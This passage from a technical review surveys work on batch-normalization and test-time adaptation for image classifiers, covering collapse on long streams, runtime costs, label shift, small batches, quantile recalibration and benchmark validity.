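The order is the reverse of what they found for the ResNet-50, where training only the affine parameters beat training the whole network. But both the architecture and the training signal differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Having no BN layers can also hurt. A small convolutional network with GroupNorm improved by at most 0.6 points under self-learning on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while the same network with BN improved by 12.7 points and performed much better afterwards.

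### Collapse on long streams

Most of these experiments restart the model for every corruption, so it never has to adapt for long, but a model in a deployed camera might have to adapt for months. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for such long adaptation, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each test run is a stream of 7.5 million images. The longest test in common use before then joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into one sequence of 750,000 images.

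Every image in CCC has two corruptions. As the stream advances, one fades in steps of a quarter of a severity level while the other grows, as fog might turn to rain. The group wanted to keep the difficulty constant, because otherwise a fall in accuracy could be due to harder images. So they measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination of corruptions and severities, 463 million images in total, and chose paths along which it stayed near 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each difficulty has three orderings at each of three speeds of change, which makes 27 runs.

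The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent. The last column averages the three CCC levels with two shorter test sets.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| BN adaptation | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 | 28.9 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Robust pseudo-labeling | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 35.5 |
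| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 | 37.9 |

Tent ended far below the unadapted network, and so did robust pseudo-labeling, which Schneider had helped develop two years earlier. Of the earlier methods, only BN adaptation and EATA beat the unadapted network on all five sets. EATA minimizes entropy on selected images and penalizes large departures from the original parameter values. RDumb selects images the same way but, instead of using the penalty, restores the original parameters every 1,000 batches.

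The reason BN adaptation survives is that it carries nothing forward. Write θ₀ for the original weights and *X*ₜ for batch number *t*. The statistics at step *t* depend only on θ₀ and *X*ₜ, so a bad estimate spoils one batch and then disappears. (A running average keeps old batches for a while, but their weight shrinks.) Tent instead computes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla H(\theta_t;X_t)$$

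where η is the learning rate. The predictions that drive each update come from parameters that all earlier updates have shaped. When Tent reinforces a wrong guess, the altered network makes similar wrong guesses more readily, and later updates reinforce those too. The objective offers no protection, because a network that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence has zero entropy. In a simplified model of a BN layer and a linear layer, Press and colleagues found that entropy minimization could either settle at high accuracy or improve and then collapse, depending on the noise in the data. The weights kept growing in both the model and a real network, but in the real one they exploded only after accuracy had gone, too late to serve as a warning.

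Resets work because adaptation is fast. On the holdout corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset every 1,000 batches therefore loses part of the benefit for roughly a fifth of the time. Even then, accuracy falls only to the level of BN adaptation, because RDumb re-estimates the BN statistics on every batch. The interval mattered little between 500 and 2,000 batches. Adaptation can still lower accuracy despite the resets. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

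Schneider (2024) presents the three papers as one sequence in *Robust machine learning for neuroscientific inference*, a doctoral thesis at the Swiss university EPFL. According to the thesis, BN adaptation considerably improves error rates, self-learning is more powerful but prone to collapse over long periods, and periodic resetting is "the only effective solution right now". The last claim is somewhat stronger than the results in *RDumb*, where EATA also held up with a ResNet-50. EATA did collapse with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with resets.

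Many methods train the adapting network on the predictions of a second copy, the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the adapting network's. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the original weights contribute less and less to such a teacher. With the usual setting, the teacher keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, so after 5,000 batches the original weights contribute less than 1%. The researchers froze the teacher, which is another way to prevent collapse. Over five long tests with batches of 64, this raised the average accuracy of one method, AdaContrast, from 38.2% to 50.4%. But freezing the teacher can also limit how well a network adapts, and the accuracy of another method, CoTTA, fell from 52.8% to 35.4% on repeated ImageNet-C.

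RDumb still had the best average in those tests, at 53.3%. Per-batch BN statistics reached 46.4%, compared with 36.4% for the unadapted networks and 17.4% for Tent. They also did better than all four teacher-based methods in their original form. With batches of ten, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher did best at 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for RDumb.

### Counting the running time

By the mid-2020s, BN adaptation had become a standard baseline, and some benchmarks had begun to measure the resources adaptation uses. Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, tested methods on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. They assumed that a phone or security camera adapts occasionally on a few stored images and then runs with frozen parameters. With 512 images, a self-learning method called SHOT reached 2.25 times the accuracy of the unadapted model while using only 8% more peak memory.

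Processing time is a bigger problem. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed nine methods on a desktop graphics card, using a ResNet-50 and the most severe level of ImageNet-C. They list BN adaptation under its older name, AdaBN. In their strictest test, a new batch of 64 images arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as the unadapted network can process them, and any batch the system misses counts as wrong.

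| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy without time limit | Batches served at full load | Accuracy at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| BN adaptation | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 41.2% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 25.1% | 11.5% |

BN adaptation takes 1.03 times the normal running time that the group allowed for, and Tent takes 2.43 times. CMF, the most accurate method without a time limit, does worse than no adaptation at full load because it misses three quarters of the batches. BN adaptation scored highest of all nine methods in this test. But when batches arrive more slowly, methods have time to train between them, and ETA, which is EATA without the penalty, often scores highest.

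Sreeram and colleagues also tried a setting close to the one in *BoTTA*, in which a method gets one extra second to adapt to each corruption and must then freeze. BN adaptation is fast enough to continue to the end, and it reached 31.7% accuracy. Five of the six methods that train parameters fell to 0.1% after freezing, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. They had discarded the source statistics before seeing enough images to replace them. The sixth, a variant of SHOT, had kept its source statistics and scored 32.2%. The 2020 paper's blend of old and new statistics was designed for this shortage of images and might have helped some of the other five.

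## Critiques of the method from 2021 to 2026

In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021), the most direct critique of BN adaptation, Collin Burns and Jacob Steinhardt argued that the method helps a lot with only a narrow set of shifts and does harm with some others. They tested AdaBN (*N* = 0) using a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet datasets and a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of small images. The figures are accuracy in percent, and a later paragraph explains the last column.

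| Test set | Unadapted | Adapted | Adapted on augmented images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| TinyImageNet, corrupted | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |

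Schneider and colleagues had already reported some of these limits. Their tests showed little or no gain on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and almost none when a batch mixed several corruptions. Burns and Steinhardt cited the ImageNet-A and ObjectNet results in support of their critique, and added examples where the method made performance worse and an explanation of when to expect this.

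The explanation starts from the one case in which the method works perfectly. Suppose a corruption changes every value *x* in a channel to

$$\hat{x}=a\,x+b$$

with the same *a* and *b* for every image and every position in the image. Subtracting the new mean and dividing by the new standard deviation then undoes the change exactly. But a BN layer has only one mean and one variance per channel, so it can correct only a change that all images and positions share.

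Burns and Steinhardt thought that many corruptions come close to this case because ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture and style. Like Benz and colleagues, they pointed to style transfer. They therefore expected large gains when the pictures' style changes and small gains when the objects or poses change. The table is consistent with this, although the 43% relative gain they report for Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have altered textures, amounts to three percentage points.

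### Shifts that affect only part of the data

Burns and Steinhardt broke the assumption about positions by blacking out a wide border around each picture, leaving only the middle quarter of its area visible. Adaptation lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet. The black pixels change each channel's mean, and the layer compensates by shifting and rescaling the whole picture, including the unchanged middle.

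This test is artificial, but it is relevant to one of the 2020 paper's own examples, dirt on a lens in a factory. A film of dirt over the whole lens changes all positions in the image in much the same way, but a lump in one corner affects only part of the image, and adapting to it could distort the clean part.

The losses on clean images have a related cause. During training, the smaller network saw randomly cropped pictures with black padding at the edges, and the padding produced a distinct cluster of values in some channels. Test pictures have no padding, so the cluster disappears, the mean changes and the layer corrects for a harmless shift. Burns and Steinhardt then measured the new statistics on test images cropped as in training, and classified the ordinary versions (last column of the table). This removed nearly all the loss on clean images and turned the loss on ImageNet-V2 into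 a small gain, but lowered the score on ImageNet-C by 3.6 points. Some of the reported harm therefore comes from how testers measure the statistics, which they can fix.

### When the mix of classes changes

Label shift is harder to repair. Suppose a channel responds to green, and green is evidence for a frog. If a green tint covers every picture, the channel's mean rises, and subtracting the new mean is the right correction because only pictures greener than the rest should still count as likely frogs. The mean also rises if there is no tint but most of the pictures show frogs, and subtracting it then removes the evidence that they are frogs.

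Burns and Steinhardt give a version with numbers. Two classes are equally common in training, and their values follow normal distributions with means of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier with its boundary at zero gets 2.3% of them wrong. Now let seven eighths of the target images belong to the lower class and change nothing else. The mean becomes

$$\tfrac{7}{8}(-2)+\tfrac{1}{8}(2)=-1.5$$

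Subtracting it moves the lower class from −2 to −0.5, so 31% of its images fall on the wrong side of zero. The total error rises from 2.3% to 27%, although the original classifier was still working well.

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, proved that under pure label shift this correction always goes the wrong way. Let the class means be −μ and +μ, the standard deviation σ, and the share of the upper class π. The best boundary and the overall mean are then

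$$t^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},\qquad m=\mu(2\pi-1)$$

and they always have opposite signs. In the example the best boundary is +0.49, because a rarer class needs stronger evidence, while recentering in effect moves the boundary to −1.5. If the whole distribution had instead moved by −1.5 with the classes still balanced, the mean would be the same and recentering would be right. So the mean alone cannot settle whether to adapt, however many images go into it.

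The 2020 paper's blend of training and test-batch statistics would reduce the error. With *N* = 16 and eight images, the batch gets a third of the weight, so the boundary moves only to −0.5 and the error is 5.9% instead of 27%. But Schneider and colleagues found that *N* = 0, which uses only the batch statistics, works well with 100 images or more, and a larger batch with the same class imbalance has the same wrong mean.

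When Burns and Steinhardt adapted their network to corrupted CIFAR-10 images of a single class, accuracy fell below 50%. It stayed high when they left the last 16 of the network's 37 batch normalization layers unadapted, but leaving the first layers unadapted instead did not help. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colors, which all classes share, and late layers to patterns that distinguish classes. Adapting only the early layers is therefore an easy precaution when the mix of classes is uncertain.

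### Streams that nobody can shuffle

Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling test images to avoid batches that contain only one class. This is possible on a benchmark, where all the images are available from the start. A live camera delivers images in the order they are taken, and a wildlife camera may film the same herd for an hour. The operator could store a day's images and shuffle them, but then either the predictions would come late or the normalization statistics would reflect the previous day's weather. Shuffling also doesn't help at a site where most images show the herd.

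Jhawar and Wang measured how much image order matters by arranging the same images in two ways, at random and with similar classes close together. For each stream they compared five options: no adaptation, BN adaptation, Tent and two later methods. Changing only the order changed the best option in 157 of 270 pairs of streams on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and in 33 of 36 pairs on DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. No adaptation was best in all 36 DomainNet streams with similar classes close together. Plain BN adaptation was never the best of the five in the 765 streams they built, though Tent includes it as a step.

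In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022), Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues compared adaptation methods in seven test scenarios, choosing each method's settings once and keeping them fixed. Some scenarios had a few very common classes and many rare ones, and others presented videos or one class after another. Averaged over three versions of ResNet-50, accuracy was 51.0% without adaptation, 46.9% with BN adaptation and 38.4% with Tent. The researchers concluded that existing methods do well only in narrowly defined setups.

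The average somewhat understates how well BN adaptation can perform, because only two of the seven scenarios contained artificial corruptions, where it is strongest, and batches held just 16 images. Still, an operator who does not know what conditions a camera will face has no reason to expect the two favorable scenarios. The group's own method, LAME, averaged 55.0%. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its predictions so that images with similar features in a batch tend to get the same label. LAME benefits from runs of similar images, which distort BN statistics, but it gives no noticeable gain on shuffled, balanced data.

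In September 2026, Paul (2026) trained networks on one of three collections of real leaf photographs and tested them on another, in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*. One collection was photographed in a studio against a white background, and the other two in the field. Before adaptation, the networks' macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every disease equal weight, averaged 0.436 across collections.

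| Network | Average change with BN adaptation | Transfers improved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.119 | 0 of 6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.060 | 2 of 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.013 | 3 of 6 |

The abstract's claim that adaptation "uniformly harms" transfer is too strong, since adaptation improved results in five of the 18 cases. The harm grew with the difference in class frequencies between the two collections (rank correlation 0.621, p = 0.009), as the theory of label shift predicts. However, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the 18 cases are six transfers repeated with three networks and so include at most six distinct differences in class frequencies. Backgrounds and lighting also differed between the collections and could account for some of the harm.

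Paul adds that performance drops more in networks with more BN layers, and counts about 53, 30 and 26 such layers in the three networks. The standard versions have 53, 49 and 52, so the number of layers cannot explain why ResNet-50 did so much worse. The result still matters because Schneider and colleagues recommended adaptation for uses like this one, where the camera and location change. Stronger augmentation during training, by contrast, improved 15 of the 18 cases, by 0.070 on average.

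### Small batches and small shifts

In the 2020 experiments, using batch statistics with no weight on the source statistics risked lowering accuracy when batches had fewer than about eight images. Later work also found that batch size matters little once batches are reasonably large. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested six corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 68.5% without adaptation and 82.3%, 83.4% and 83.6% with batches of 32, 128 and 512. They didn't test batches smaller than 32, so the study doesn't cover the sizes that caused problems in 2020.

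In Schneider and colleagues' full test of 15 corruptions at five severities, adaptation lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions. All seven were mild: slight or moderate brightening, light fog, and the weakest contrast change and defocus blur. The unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate on these. The losses were small, such as 0.8 points for the weakest brightening, while the average gain on noise was 26 points.

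The theorem by Jhawar and Wang explains why mild corruptions are the risky ones. They take the same two classes as before, now balanced, and move all target values by δ. A user can keep the old boundary or recenter it on the mean of *n* unlabeled images. Near the best boundary, the extra error grows with the square of the boundary's displacement. Keeping the old boundary leaves it off by δ. Recentering leaves it off by the sampling error of the mean, whose average square is (μ² + σ²)/*n*. The two choices are equally good at about

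$$\delta_c\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{n}}$$

and recentering wins for any larger shift. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the critical shift is about 0.79 for eight images, 0.40 for 32 and 0.20 for 128. If there is no shift at all, recentering on eight images raises the error from 2.3% to 5.8%.

The μ² in the formula comes from the mix of classes. Even if both classes are equally common overall, a batch of eight images may well include six of one class, and this chance imbalance moves the mean just as label shift does. It accounts for four fifths of the noise in the example. So in this model, small batches and uneven classes are largely the same problem.

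A real network has many channels and more than two classes, so the theorem's formula can't give a safe batch size for it. The theorem also compares only two options, using the training statistics alone or the test batch's statistics alone. In the squared-error formula behind the 2020 blend, one option overtakes the other at the same point, but the formula also shows that a well-chosen mixture beats both. The theorem is therefore a good argument against using a small batch's statistics alone, but a weaker one against the method Schneider and colleagues proposed, which blends the two.

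Another approach is to stop estimating statistics from the batch. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) adapt to one image at a time with a method called OriTTA. Before the network is used, they generate one synthetic image per class that it classifies with high confidence, and use these images and the final layer's weights to set a target point for each class. If a test image's features lie near the target for its predicted class, a small training step moves them closer. The method also keeps one recent image per predicted class, and restores the original network if the adapted one assigns more than a quarter of these images to the same class.

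On the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions, OriTTA reached 73.4% accuracy when images arrived one at a time in shuffled order and 69.0% when each class arrived as one block. Using a network of the same design, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured 56.5% without adaptation and 79.6% with BN adaptation in batches of 200. BN adaptation therefore still looks better when large shuffled batches are available. OriTTA is meant for streams without such batches, but it requires training steps that BN adaptation does not.

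### Other normalization layers and whole distributions

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend adapting networks that use group or layer normalization instead of batch normalization, because mixed corruptions, small batches and uneven classes all bias batch normalization's statistics. In their tests, the adaptation method Tent became much less accurate with a batch-normalized network once batches fell below eight images, but was far steadier with networks that used group or layer normalization.

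Group normalization is steadier than batch normalization, but it can still fail during adaptation. On severe noise, Tent made a ResNet-50 with group normalization assign every image to the same class. Niu and colleagues therefore added a filter for unreliable images, a training step less sensitive to bad updates, and penalties on features that begin to favor one class. This reply to the critics gives up BN adaptation and its clear advantage over unadapted group normalization when each batch contains a single corruption.

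Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, kept the original idea and extended it from the mean and variance to the whole distribution of each channel. They record the channel's percentiles on 10,000 training images. For each test batch they compute the percentiles again and map every value to its old counterpart. A value *x* between the batch's percentiles *p*ⱼᵗ and *p*ⱼ₊₁ᵗ becomes

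$$p_j^{s}+\frac{x-p_j^{t}}{p_{j+1}^{t}-p_j^{t}}\,\bigl(p_{j+1}^{s}-p_j^{s}\bigr)$$

where *s* marks the training percentiles. A value at the batch's 90th percentile, for instance, moves to the 90th percentile of the training images. In theory this undoes any corruption that changes a channel's values without changing their order, whereas correcting the mean and variance undoes only a shift and a rescaling. Because the extreme percentiles of a small batch are unreliable, Mehrbod and colleagues match them to averages over many small samples of training data.

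These are their accuracies on ImageNet-C in percent, with batches of 512 images:

| Network | Severity | Unadapted | BN adaptation | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 3 | 41.6 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 5 | 19.4 | 32.9 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 3 | 55.7 | – | 58.1 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 5 | 32.6 | – | 37.3 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 3 | 60.0 | – | 63.8 |
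| Vision transformer, pretrained | 5 | 40.6 | – | 45.9 |

The results for the BN network help answer the referee's 2020 question about changes beyond the mean and variance. Matching the full shape of every channel's distribution adds only 1.3 points to a gain of 11.5 or 13.5, so most of the remaining loss probably has other causes.

More usefully, networks without batch normalization gain two to five points, so a method like the 2020 one can help them after all. But the percentiles still come from the test batch and depend on its mix of classes, so this method should also be vulnerable to label shift.

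### Malicious images in a batch

BN adaptation makes the prediction for each image depend on the others in its batch, which is a security risk when outsiders can submit images. Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that malicious images in a batch can change the predictions for the harmless ones. *MedBN* (2024) proposed replacing means with medians as a defense, because a few extreme values shift a median much less than a mean. The risk is greatest for a service that pools images from many users, and small for a factory camera whose input outsiders can't control. As another defense, an operator can measure the statistics once on trusted images and then freeze them, which Nado and colleagues had found reduced accuracy very little.

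### Whether ImageNet-C still tests unfamiliar images

The last criticism concerns the benchmark, ImageNet-C. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that the huge collections of web images used to train some models already contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Most of ImageNet-C is therefore familiar to these models, and a good score may reflect exposure in training more than an ability to handle new distortions. The paper introduces a test set for such models, with distortions designed to be rare even on the web.

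This leaves the main results of 2020 intact, because they come from networks trained only on ImageNet, but it changes how to interpret the method's failure on networks pretrained on Instagram images. Schneider and colleagues suggested that such pretraining can remove the shift in means and variances. If the Instagram images included corruptions similar to those in ImageNet-C, that may be true only for corruptions in the networks' training data. The same networks might still benefit from adaptation to a new distortion, but ImageNet-C is the wrong test of that.
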